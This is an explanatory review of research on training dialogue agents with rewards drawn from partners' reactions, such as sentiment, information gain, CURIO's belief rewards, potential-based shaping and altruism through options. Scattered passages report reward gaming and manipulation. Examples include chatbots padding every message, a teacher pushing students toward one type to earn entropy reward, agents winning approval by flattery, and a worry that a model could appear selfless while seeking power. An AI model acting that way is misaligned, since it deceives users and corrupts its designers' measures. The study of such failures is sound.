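Chatbots with the KL penalty averaged between 13.98 and 14.67, compared with 11.07 and 11.91 for two versions of Q-learning without it. The basic version without the penalty learned to ask a question every turn and to make every message the maximum 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), using phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised chatbots wrote more realistic sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

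In a further comparison, the researchers trained a separate chatbot on each reward, all with the KL penalty. They trained another on the upvotes and downvotes that users could give to individual messages.

| Reward used alone | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 15.40 |
| Question | 14.71 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 |
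| Laughter | 12.98 |
| Semantic similarity | 12.43 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals such as sentiment are a more scalable way to learn what people like than votes. Users were told to vote but seldom did, which left too little data to learn from. The result is therefore better evidence that votes are scarce than that they are inaccurate.

The ranking is stronger evidence for rewarding sentiment than for rewarding reactions in general. The second-place chatbot was trained on the question reward, which doesn't depend on the reply, and the one trained on laughter did no better than the one trained on votes. The margins of error are also wide, about ±1.5 points for sentiment and ±1.65 for votes, so the two ranges overlap.

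A footnote reports that the trained chatbots drew better reactions from users than the pretrained model did, as measured by the rewards, but their quality ratings did not improve. The researchers explain that their rewards don't fully cover what makes a conversation good. Similarly, among the penalised chatbots, the version that drew the most reward in its best conversations did not get the highest ratings.

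All these chatbots were poor by later standards. None of the versions in the main comparison averaged more than 2.6 out of 7 for quality, so the study doesn't show whether the same rewards would improve a competent model. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) continued the work, again using free conversations, measures of implicit satisfaction and offline training.

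### Simulated users with moods

More recent studies often replace the human partner with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The simulator can score the simulated user's mood after every message, which few people would do for their own mood, but it may not closely resemble a real user.

In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, the simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each message from the model in training, the simulator reasons about how the message would make this user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes a reply. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

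$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The conversation ends when the user's goal is met, the score falls to zero, or ten turns have passed. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios on subjects such as academic stress and quarrels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and told it to improve its "friend's" mood or bring the two of them closer.

On the Sentient Benchmark, a test with the same kind of simulated user, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The share of conversations that reached the top of the emotion scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Without the written reasoning, the same algorithm reached 61.7, and models trained this way tended to settle on stock phrases like "I'm here for you". Mathematics scores barely changed.

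The paper calls the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through explicit reasoning steps. This is a weaker sense than in mathematics, where a program can check an answer against the correct one. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning to please that particular model.

Training changed the model's style as well as its score. The model offered solutions at first, but mostly praise and empathy by the end. In the best version, a strategy the researchers call deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent. Advice stayed rare, but its effect on the simulated user's mood changed from negative to positive, which suggests that the model learned when advice would be welcome.

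Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulator, which accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings and needs. Models trained with it did worse. The best version scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the version without written reasoning scored only 19.8. Models trained with the easier simulator did better even when tested with the demanding one. The researchers suggest that reserved users give a model too little feedback to improve on early in training. If so, the approach may work least well with people who keep their feelings to themselves.

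#### Finding the message that helped

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message improved the user's mood. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, give credit to individual turns. Their simulator tracks two numbers between 0 and 100: the intensity of the user's negative emotion, $a$, and the state of the relationship, $t$, meaning how far the user trusts the model and is willing to engage with it. The reward for turn $\tau$ is

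$$r_\tau = \frac{(a_{\tau-1} - a_\tau) + (t_\tau - t_{\tau-1})}{200},$$

so a fall in negative emotion counts as much as an equal rise in trust. If an apology lowers the user's anger from 80 to 70 and raises trust from 20 to 24, it earns $(10 + 4)/200 = 0.07$.

The researchers combine these rewards with a score for the final state. They run several conversations from the same scenario and reinforce the messages in those that end better than average. Within each conversation, they then subtract the average turn reward from each turn reward and multiply the result by 15. For example, if a conversation has turn rewards of 0.07, 0.01 and −0.02, the average is 0.02 and the three messages receive adjustments of +0.75, −0.15 and −0.60. Because the adjustments add up to zero, they shift credit between messages without changing how the conversation as a whole compares with the others.

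The scenarios fall into four types. In Support, the user is upset about something outside the conversation. In Repair, the model has made a mistake and has to win back trust. In Charm, it has to build a relationship from nothing. In Defense, it has to hold a boundary under pressure from the user. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,009 scenarios and tested it on 213 others. A score of zero means the user ended in the same state as at the start.

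| Qwen3-8B | Charm | Defense | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Trained on the final score only | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| With turn rewards, average not subtracted | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |

The turn rewards account for most of the improvement. The improvement also carried over to a simulator not used in training, where the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6.

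Zhu and colleagues checked their simulators against people more thoroughly than Wang and colleagues did. They collected more than 4,000 human comparisons between 15 existing models, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the main simulator's ranking. Both simulators rated their own underlying model too highly. The evidence that training helped comes from simulators and from tests marked by other language models, not from the human comparisons, which covered the existing models.

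### A robot in a shopping mall

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested three definitions of a good reaction in a Japanese shopping mall. They placed Sota, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot, beside the mall's floor maps for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with passers-by in more than 1,400 encounters. The robot had six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed wording.

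An encounter counted as a success under the first reward if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7. The second required the visitor and robot to close the conversation with thanks or a goodbye, and the third required at least two exchanges. The researchers ran about 480 encounters with each reward.

The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each style's true success rate. Before each encounter, the program draws one random value from every distribution and uses the style with the highest value. It uses successful styles more and more often, but still occasionally tries a style with few trials because that style's distribution is wide.

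| Reward | Style chosen most often | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 or 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| Proper closing | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| At least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

Fast, detailed speech kept people for a second exchange as well as any other style, but when the program was rewarded for polite endings, none of the eight conversations in that style ended with thanks or a goodbye. The sample is small because the program quickly stopped using a style that kept failing. Still, rewarding longer conversations would have produced a noticeably different robot from rewarding polite endings.

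The experiment doesn't show how much the robot gained by learning. The researchers also tested randomly chosen styles, but mostly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so they judged the comparison unfair. Three of the researchers scored the closing and exchange rewards by watching each encounter through a camera and deciding by majority vote whether it had succeeded.

### Keywords and likes

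Interpreting a reaction can also take very little computation. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri et al., 2026) searches the user's next message for keywords. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. If the next message changes the subject, the program shrinks the reward, because the message then reveals little about the previous answer.

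The system stores notes about the user, such as a preference for Python in programming tasks. The reward leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts a list of numbers that represents the user and helps decide which notes the model sees. A complaint may have nothing to do with the notes, so the system scales down the adjustment when the user complains. It multiplies the adjustment by 0.9 if it had found no relevant note, since a missing note is a likely cause, and by 0.2 if it had found one, since the model probably had the right note and still answered badly. Without this scaling, the numbers grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

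The researchers tested the system on mathematics and programming with 60 simulated users, each of whom returned for 60 sessions. It completed 55.2% of the tasks, against 54.4% for a system that wrote itself a summary after each session and 54.3% for a model with no memory. The difference from the summary system was not statistically significant. The system more clearly reduced users' effort. Fewer of its sessions ran out of turns than the summary system's (26.4% against 28.8%), and its users had to write about 7% less.

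Hao and colleagues acknowledge that keywords miss anything a user expresses in other words. They have built a replacement in which a language model judges the reply, but have not yet tested how it affects learning.

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, applied the idea to a simulated social network. Thirty language-model agents discussed climate change for 15 rounds, with three actions each per round. They could post, comment, send private messages or do nothing, and they voted on what others had written. Different rewards paid them for receiving comments and messages, for likes, for mentions by other agents, and for the tone of what others sent them. The last of these, called emotional support, was

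$$R = \frac{1}{\max\{1, n\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i + 1}{2},$$

where $n$ is the number of comments and messages the agent received and $s_i$ is the sentiment of each, from −1 to 1. An agent that receives one warm message can score 1, while an agent that receives twenty neutral ones scores 0.5. An agent that nobody writes to scores 0, the same as one that receives only abuse.

Each agent learned by seeing its latest reward in its instructions and planning its next actions accordingly, with no change to its network. Rewards generally rose over the rounds, most easily for an objective that depended mainly on seeing new topics. Rewards that depended on other agents' cooperation were harder to raise. A "coach" model that gave tips brought only modest gains. Emotional support was high largely because most agents were friendly anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that some objectives are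 unattainable in principle, because an agent would have to control the others to achieve them.

### What a pleasant reaction leaves out

Which draft earns more reward depends on how a good reaction is defined. The user who received a chatty draft answered "Too casual. Make it formal." If the first draft had been formal, the user might have written "Thanks!" and left. A sentiment reward would presumably favour the formal draft. A reward for words elicited would favour the chatty one, because the complaint has five words and the thanks has one. A reward for longer conversations would also favour the chatty draft, because the user had to ask for a correction. A long conversation with a companion chatbot may be a sign of enjoyment, but someone who wants an email usually wants to be finished.

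A pleasant reply is also weak evidence that the work was good. If the formal draft gives the wrong date for a meeting, the user may thank the chatbot, send the email and discover the mistake the next day, after the agent has already been rewarded. This is less of a problem in emotional-support conversations, where the user's feelings are a large part of the purpose. That may be why the recent studies with the largest gains come from that field, and it's a reason not to expect the same gains in tasks with a correct answer. An agent may also learn to win approval by flattery or other manipulation.

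In some conversations a good agent has to disappoint the user. All 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero in the Defense scenarios, which the researchers attribute to rigid refusals and long, formulaic answers. They define a good outcome as one in which the model keeps the boundary and the user is less frustrated, but their formula includes only emotion and trust. A model that gave in might therefore score well, unless the simulator's instructions for that user prevented it.

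A pleasantness score also applies to the whole message. If the chatty draft had the right date, a low score would discourage giving that date as well as the chatty tone.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) proposes splitting the score for each turn into two rewards, one for improving the user's emotional state and one for improving their cognitive state, with weights that depend on what the user needs at that moment. For someone in distress, comfort could count for more at first and a clearer view of the problem later. The user with the email presumably needs very little comfort, so nearly all the weight should go to the second reward. To set the weights, the system has to judge what each user needs, and rewarding pleasant reactions does not train it to make that judgment.

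## Rewarding what the reply reveals about the partner

A complaint can be useful to an agent if it reveals something about the person who made it. If a user responds to a drafted email with "Too casual. Make it formal.", the chatbot has more reason to make that user's next email formal too. Some researchers therefore reward an agent for how much it learns about its partner from each reply, whether or not the partner is pleased. They hope the agent will learn to ask good questions early and use the answers later.

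### Information gain in a booking system

Geishauser, Hu and colleagues tried this in systems that help people find a restaurant or complete a similar task. In *What Does the User Want?* (2021), the system has a fixed list of things to find out, such as price range and area. For each item, a belief tracker gives every possible value a probability. One policy asks the user questions, and a second does everything else, including giving information and saying goodbye. The usual reward is −1 per turn, plus 20 at the end if the system completes the task. If the second policy says goodbye too early, good questions earn no final reward.

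The researchers instead rewarded the questioning policy for information gain, which they defined as the distance between the tracker's probabilities before and after the reply. They measured this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms.

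In their example, the system asks about price and the user answers, "Something cheap please." The tracker, which had no information about price, now assigns probabilities of 0.5 to cheap, 0.3 to moderate and 0.2 to expensive, a distance of 1 from its previous estimate. The system asks the user to confirm, and the probability of cheap rises to 0.95, a further distance of 0.22. The user then asks for the address, but the system says goodbye and the task fails. The usual reward is therefore −1 for each question, while information gain rewards both questions.

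For training, the researchers simplified the reward to +1 if the distance was at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Their algorithm, FeudalGain, matched or beat the best earlier results in 14 of 18 simulated environments. It did well even with a 30% error rate in the system's understanding, but slightly worse with an "unfriendly" simulated user. A trial with human users also supported the method.

Geishauser and colleagues contrast their information-gain reward with curiosity, which fades as the agent learns to predict its environment. Their reward persists because the system has to find out what each new user wants. They gave it only for questions, since a user may volunteer information after an unrelated action.

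The distance measures how far the tracker's beliefs moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth. If the tracker records "cheap" as "expensive", the question earns the same reward. A reply that moved the tracker from 0.95 back to its earlier uncertainty would also earn 0.22.

### CURIO and its six rewards

Wan and colleagues, again including Natasha Jaques, applied the idea to open conversation with language models. Their method, CURIO, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Many methods of personalising a chatbot need a long record of the user's past behaviour, which a new user doesn't have. CURIO instead trains the chatbot to learn about the user during the conversation.

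Each user has a hidden type, $u^*$, such as a student's preferred way of learning. A separate user model reads the conversation and forms a belief about the user, which gives each possible type $u$ a probability $b_t(u)$. After the next reply, the user model updates this belief to $b_{t+1}$. The chatbot gets a reward that depends on both beliefs, in addition to the usual score at the end of the conversation.

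Suppose that half of all students learn best from stories and half from hands-on activities. A teacher chatbot suggests starting with a story, and the student agrees eagerly. If story-lovers give this reply with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(\text{story}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8.$$

Three of the six rewards pay for a change in belief. Two of these use the probability of the true type. The other uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one type is certain and highest when all types are equally likely:

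$$H(b) = -\sum_u b(u) \log b(u).$$

The table shows the teacher's reward if the belief in the student's true type rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if a misleading reply lowers it to 0.2.

| Reward | Formula | Rises to 0.8 | Falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Log gain | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| Entropy reduction | $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$ | 0.19 | 0.19 |

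Entropy reduction is the same in both cases because the user model is equally confident in both, even though it is wrong in one.

Accuracy gain and log gain also reward progress differently. Raising the belief from 0.05 to 0.10 gives the same accuracy gain as raising it from 0.85 to 0.90, but about twelve times the log gain. Log gain therefore rewards correcting a serious misjudgement more than making an almost certain belief slightly more certain.

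Two more rewards depend on the current level instead of the change. One is how probable the true type now is, and the other is how little uncertainty remains. The last reward is information gain, here the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one. In the example, it is 0.19 in both cases, the same as entropy reduction, but the two can differ. If the belief moves from 0.8 in one type to 0.8 in the other, the uncertainty hasn't changed, so entropy reduction is zero, while information gain is 0.83. Moving back gives another 0.83.

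### Results with simulated users

Wan and colleagues tested CURIO in two settings with simulated users. In one, the chatbot recommended exercise and had to know about the user to succeed. CURIO significantly improved the recommendations. In the other, a teacher chatbot explained topics to students with different learning styles. Knowing a student's style was useful but wasn't the goal of the lesson. CURIO also generalised better to new users than ordinary multi-turn RLHF, which suggests that the chatbot had learned to find out about users instead of memorising particular ones.

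In the teaching experiment, the researchers compared conversations with those of a teacher that had no curiosity reward. A win rate of 50% means the two did equally well.

| Reward | Win rate on personalisation | Win rate on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Log gain | 74% | 57.5% |

Both rewards made the teacher much better at adapting to students. The teacher maintained conversation quality only with log gain, although the paper's summary says that CURIO maintains it. With accuracy gain, the teacher lost the quality comparison more often than it won.

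Rewards for the level of knowledge about the partner made conversations longer. We would expect this from the formulas, because a teacher that is 90% sure of a student's type after three messages can earn nearly the full reward again after every later message. A reward for the change in knowledge would be small by then.

The entropy rewards caused a different problem by leading the teacher to push students towards one type. The teacher could reduce the user model's uncertainty by finding out how a student liked to learn, but also by persuading every student to ask for the same thing.

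### Needing the right answer

Accuracy gain and log gain discourage pushing students, because the teacher loses reward when the user model assigns high probability to the wrong type. But computing these rewards requires the student's true type. Researchers assign that type in a simulation, but it isn't available to a deployed chatbot, and many real users don't fit neatly into any type on a list.

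Developers can still deploy a chatbot that has learned from simulated users, because once it has learned to ask useful questions it no longer needs the reward. But if they want it to keep learning from real users, they can compute only the rewards that don't use the true type. One of these is entropy reduction, which led the simulated teacher to push its students.

Entropy reduction would be a good substitute if the user model's confidence were always justified. A well-calibrated model that is 80% sure is right four times in five. Its average log gain in the example is then

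$$0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.19,$$

the same as the entropy reduction. In general, when the user model follows Bayes' rule correctly, the averages of log gain, entropy reduction and information gain are all equal to the mutual information between the user's type and the reply.

This relationship doesn't hold when the teacher pushes students to agree. Suppose the teacher gets every student to agree to a story, while the user model still takes agreement to mean an 80% chance that the student loves stories. The model is then right only half the time. The average log gain falls to about −0.22, which would discourage the teacher from pushing, but entropy reduction still gives a reward of 0.19. Entropy reduction is therefore reliable only while the user model interprets replies accurately, and an agent can make those interpretations inaccurate by changing how people reply.

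*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) suggests a way to do without the true type. Its agents, which have no conversation partner, write down beliefs about their surroundings and earn reward when later observations support those beliefs. The system stores any belief an agent can't check yet and leaves it out of the reward until evidence arrives. A chatbot could similarly write down that a user prefers formal emails and check this against the user's next request. However, some users never return, and a student who has been talked into liking stories might then confirm the teacher's mistaken belief.

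### Does the reward change the best policy?

Adding a reward can change what an agent tries to achieve. A well-known theorem describes a kind of bonus that doesn't. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in 1999 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state $s$ a number. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

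This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls, so it can't build up reward by going back and forth between the same states. The bonus may help the agent learn faster, but it doesn't change which policy is best. By the same theorem, any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

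Accuracy gain, log gain and entropy reduction all have this form when $\gamma = 1$. The potential is the belief in the true type for accuracy gain, the logarithm of that belief for log gain, and the negative of the entropy for entropy reduction. Wan and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem by Eck and colleagues as a guarantee that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem extends potential-based shaping to environments with hidden information.

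However, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the guarantee needs another condition when an interaction ends after a limited number of steps. The return with the bonus, $U_\Phi$, differs from the original return, $U$, as follows:

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Here $s_0$ is the first state and $s_N$ is the last. The potentials in between cancel because each one is added at one step and subtracted at the next. The agent can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions help determine $s_N$ and therefore $\Phi(s_N)$.

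Suppose the user model's belief in a student's true type goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and finally to 0.9. The accuracy gains are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, the final belief minus the initial one. Over the whole conversation, the bonus therefore rewards how accurate the user model is at the end.

That bonus can change which policy is best. In an example from Grześ, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without the bonus, it should choose the first. With the bonus and no discounting, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so it should choose the second. Similarly, a teacher might give up part of a good lesson to end with a more certain belief about the student.

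Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at the state where the interaction ends. In the teaching example, the bonus for the last step would then be $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$ instead of 0.3, and the total would be −0.5. Every conversation that started from a belief of 0.5 would have the same total, so the bonus could no longer favour one policy over another.

Grześ also points out that Eck and colleagues proved their result only in the limit of an infinitely long interaction, where discounting shrinks the final potential to zero. But conversations are short, so the final potential still affects the total reward. CURIO rewards the accuracy gain from the last reply just as it does for earlier replies, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

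Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. For exercise recommendations, the original reward already depends on knowing the user, so a bonus that only speeds up learning would be enough. For a lesson, the designer may want the teacher to give the student's learning style more weight than it has in the original reward. In that case, setting the final potential to zero would remove that extra weight.

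The win rates fit the view that the bonus changed the teacher's goal. If the goal hadn't changed, personalisation could still have improved because the original training had failed to find the best policy, but it is harder to see why conversation quality would get worse with accuracy gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training with the bonus may not have found the best policy either.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for converting intrinsic rewards to a potential-based form without changing which policies are best. In two small grid puzzles, the method stopped an agent from settling on a poor policy and could speed up training. A similar conversion might prevent rewards for how much the agent knows about the user from prolonging conversations, but it would also remove any deliberate preference for learning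 about the user.

### Learning to ask questions from a guessing game

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues trained language models with a similar reward in the game Twenty Questions. The model has up to 20 turns to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, which another language model answers. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) has no separate user model. After each answer, the program checks how probable the questioner itself now finds the secret word, by measuring the probability it gives to that word after the words "Is the secret". If $b_t$ is this probability after turn $t$, the change in belief is

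$$\Delta\mathrm{Belief}_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}.$$

This is the same as log gain in CURIO, with a secret word in place of the user's type.

Before training on this signal, the researchers tested whether it tracked progress. They had models read games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, and found that belief in the right word rose more in successful games. They also had models draft eight questions per turn, got an answer to each, and kept the question that raised the belief most. Success rates rose for all the models, which showed that the signal could be used to pick good questions. Choosing questions this way would be cheating in a real game because it requires the secret word.

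The training reward for each turn was

$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max(\Delta\mathrm{Belief}_t, 0) + r_p,$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for finding the word, $\lambda$ is the weight of the belief reward, and $r_p$ is a penalty for repeated questions, bad formatting and long games. The researchers trained two small versions of the Qwen3 model and tested them on 433 new words. A comparison method, StarPO, learned from whole games without the belief reward.

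| Model | Before reinforcement learning | StarPO | With belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.97% | 16.54% | 24.80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.34% | 24.36% | 33.72% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, found the word in 14.35% of games. The trained models also cut down on repeated questions faster than those trained with StarPO, and kept improving when the limit rose from 20 turns to 50. After training, belief in the right word rose more quickly in the larger trained model but not in the smaller one. The smaller model's success rate still improved, so faster learning about the word can't be the whole explanation.

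The formula gives no reward when belief falls, so it is not potential-based. If belief drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and then recovers, the two log changes cancel, but because the formula counts the drop as zero, the recovery adds 0.69 before weighting. An agent that maximised the total could therefore gain reward by letting its belief fall and then recover. The training algorithm limits this because it credits each question only with its own change in belief and the final result, not with later gains.

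Auzina and colleagues ignored the falls because including them produced large negative values that overwhelmed the reward for finding the word and made training unstable. The version closest to the theorem therefore did not work best. The best value of the weight $\lambda$ was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

The trained models also did better in conversations they had not practised. In one test, the model had to draw out a simulated user's background and preferences before giving advice, and it scored up to 15% higher than earlier methods. In a customer-service test, it had to identify a fault and suggest a solution. With the belief reward, the 4B model succeeded 11.13 percentage points more often than with StarPO, and the 1.7B model 5.06 points more often. The StarPO model tended to get sidetracked, while the model with the belief reward adjusted its questions to the answers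 it received.

These results partly address the problem of unknown user types. Developers can train a model on games where the right answer is known, then use its questioning skills in tasks where the answer is unknown. But the tests used simulated users, and a secret word is simpler than a person's preferences. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may have several right answers, and that rewarding belief in only one of them could make a model's answers less varied.

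### Interviewing people for an institution

A reward for new information can also do without both a user model and a right answer. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, collected 2,281 conversations between people, including oral histories, academic interviews, court hearings and journalists' interviews. They wanted to train agents that question people on behalf of an institution. Their reward for a question is the number of named entities, such as people and places, that appear for the first time in the reply:

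$$R_{t+1} = |\mathcal{E}_{t+1} \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\le t}|.$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$ contains the entities in the reply, and $\mathcal{E}_{\le t}$ contains those that either speaker had already mentioned. An interviewer therefore gets no credit when the respondent repeats a name from the question.

Counting names suits some interviews better than others. In one oral history, the interviewer asks a former Peace Corps volunteer where he had hoped to go, and he mentions South America, which would count. In an academic interview, a respondent blames criticism of an environmental policy on "ill-informed people not understanding the system properly". The reply reveals an opinion but contains no names, so it would presumably get no reward. The average reward was 1.6 in oral histories, where one long story received 223, and 0.3 in academic interviews. Counting names also doesn't distinguish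 true accounts from invented ones.

De Lima and Yang trained their models offline to imitate the human interviewers' questions, giving more weight to questions that led to more new information than expected over the rest of the conversation. They compared this with plain imitation, which weights all questions equally.

The reward brought no clear benefit. Plain imitation was slightly better at predicting what human interviewers would ask. Crowd workers rated, from 1 to 5, how effectively each question probed for information. Questions from the reward-trained model averaged 3.45, compared with 3.57 for plain imitation and 3.71 for the human interviewers. A model given only written instructions averaged 4.17, which De Lima and Yang attribute to raters preferring fuller questions. None of the models questioned a live respondent, so the experiment doesn't show which would obtain the most information.

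De Lima and Yang warn that such agents could ask leading questions, exert undue influence or expose sensitive personal information. They recommend clear consent, collecting as little data as possible and human monitoring in high-stakes settings. The count of new names doesn't measure whether answering helps or harms the partner. A student usually benefits when a teacher learns how they prefer to study, but a witness or the subject of a journalist's investigation may be worse off for every new fact they reveal.

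## Rewarding the partner's own reward or freedom of choice

A partner can give a revealing or grateful reply even when it has not benefited from the exchange. Some researchers therefore want to reward an agent only when its partner is better off, and they treat the partner's response only as evidence of that. To judge whether the partner has benefited, Hewson proposes estimating the partner's own reward. Other researchers avoid the question of what the partner wants and reward the agent for giving the partner more options.

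### Hewson's kindness objective

Hewson defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise another individual's reward. RLHF teaches a model to behave in ways people approve of, but adding an intrinsic reward for curiosity or empowerment may give it other aims. Hewson worries that the model could then appear selfless while seeking power, and proposes kindness to counteract this.

With $j$ for the model and $i$ for the partner, as in Hewson's reward formula, the objective is

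$$\max_{a_t^j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R^i(a_{t+1}^i \mid s_{t+1}^i)\big].$$

The model should choose the message $a_t^j$ that makes the partner's expected reward at the next step as high as possible. Since the model can't observe the partner's reward function $R^i$ or policy $\pi^i$, Hewson substitutes the model's own:

$$R^i(a_t^i \mid s_t^i) \approx R^j(\overline{a_t^i} \mid \overline{s_t^i}), \qquad \pi^i(s_t^i) \approx \pi^j(s_t^i).$$

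The bars mean that the model has taken the partner's perspective. In a conversation, this only requires swapping the names on the messages.

Hewson's untested algorithm, "Naive Kindness", loops through a set of conversation prompts. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a message.
2. The program adds the message to the conversation, which gives the state the partner would face.
3. The model writes a reply on the partner's behalf.
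4. The program swaps the names.
5. The program trains the model on the sum of two scores. The RLHF function scores the partner's reply, and the intrinsic reward function, IRF, scores the model's message.

Suppose the model writes a chatty draft of the formal email, then writes the user's reply, "Too casual. Make it formal." After the swap, the model appears to have asked for the email, received the draft and complained. The RLHF function scores the complaint as if the model had sent it. IRF scores the draft because an intrinsic reward depends on the reply a message receives, and the draft is the reply to the original request.

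The RLHF score is a doubtful measure of the user's welfare. A reward model trained to judge chatbot answers would rate how well a user's complaint is written. It might score a polite, detailed complaint higher than a brief "Thanks!", although the user who says thanks is better off.

Hewson also leaves IRF unspecified. If it rewards curiosity, the algorithm assumes that users enjoy surprising drafts. If it rewards kindness, the definition is circular, because the partner's reward depends on the model's, which depends on the partner's.

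The model writes both sides of the conversation, so the algorithm can't detect when a particular user wants something the model would not have predicted. A developer could use a real reply in step 3, but the program would still use the model to evaluate that reply.

Hewson acknowledges that the method lacks a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others believe and want, and that people's wishes will differ greatly from the model's own. RLHF probably also makes the model worse at taking someone else's perspective. Hewson suggests learning the partner's policy and reward from their behaviour, in parts of the network that are mostly unrelated to the model's own behaviour. The objective also leaves out everyone except the partner, who might ask the model to harm a third party.

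### Counting the partner's options

People with very different goals often need the same things first, such as money or an open door. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses this to help a partner whose goal is unknown, by rewarding a helper for increasing the number of states the partner can reach. The paper cites a theorem that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. Extra options should therefore help on average, but they may not help a particular partner.

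The researchers define three measures of choice. In the table, $S^{t+n}$ is the leader's state $n$ steps from now, $\pi_L$ is its policy and $H$ is entropy.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | $\lvert \mathrm{range}(S^{t+n} \mid s^t) \rvert$ | Number of states the leader might reach |
| Entropic choice | $H(S^{t+n} \mid s^t)$ | How evenly its probabilities are spread over those states |
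| Immediate choice | $H(\pi_L(a \mid s^t))$ | How evenly its probabilities are spread over its next actions |

A leader that is equally likely to take any of four paths has a discrete choice of 4 and an immediate choice of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the helper blocks three paths, these fall to 1 and 0. But if all four are open and the leader takes one with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01, its immediate choice is only 0.17. By this measure, a leader that strongly prefers one path has almost as little choice as a leader with only one path open.

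The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's choice. The calculation holds the helper's actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could earn reward by varying its movements.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the reward in three environments. The first was a small grid where the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to open the door if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to future reward. In a second version of the grid, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. A helper that gave high weight to future reward but looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. A helper that looked further ahead did not block it.

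In the second environment, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper's reward was the leader's immediate choice, yet the leader collected about as many apples as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward.

The third was a game of tag in which three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often with these helpers than with any comparison team, including helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers suggest that these helpers learned more because their reward gave feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

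In the foraging and tag experiments, the program calculated immediate choice from the leader's actual policy. Only the grid experiments tested whether a helper could estimate choice by watching the leader, as it would have to do with a person.

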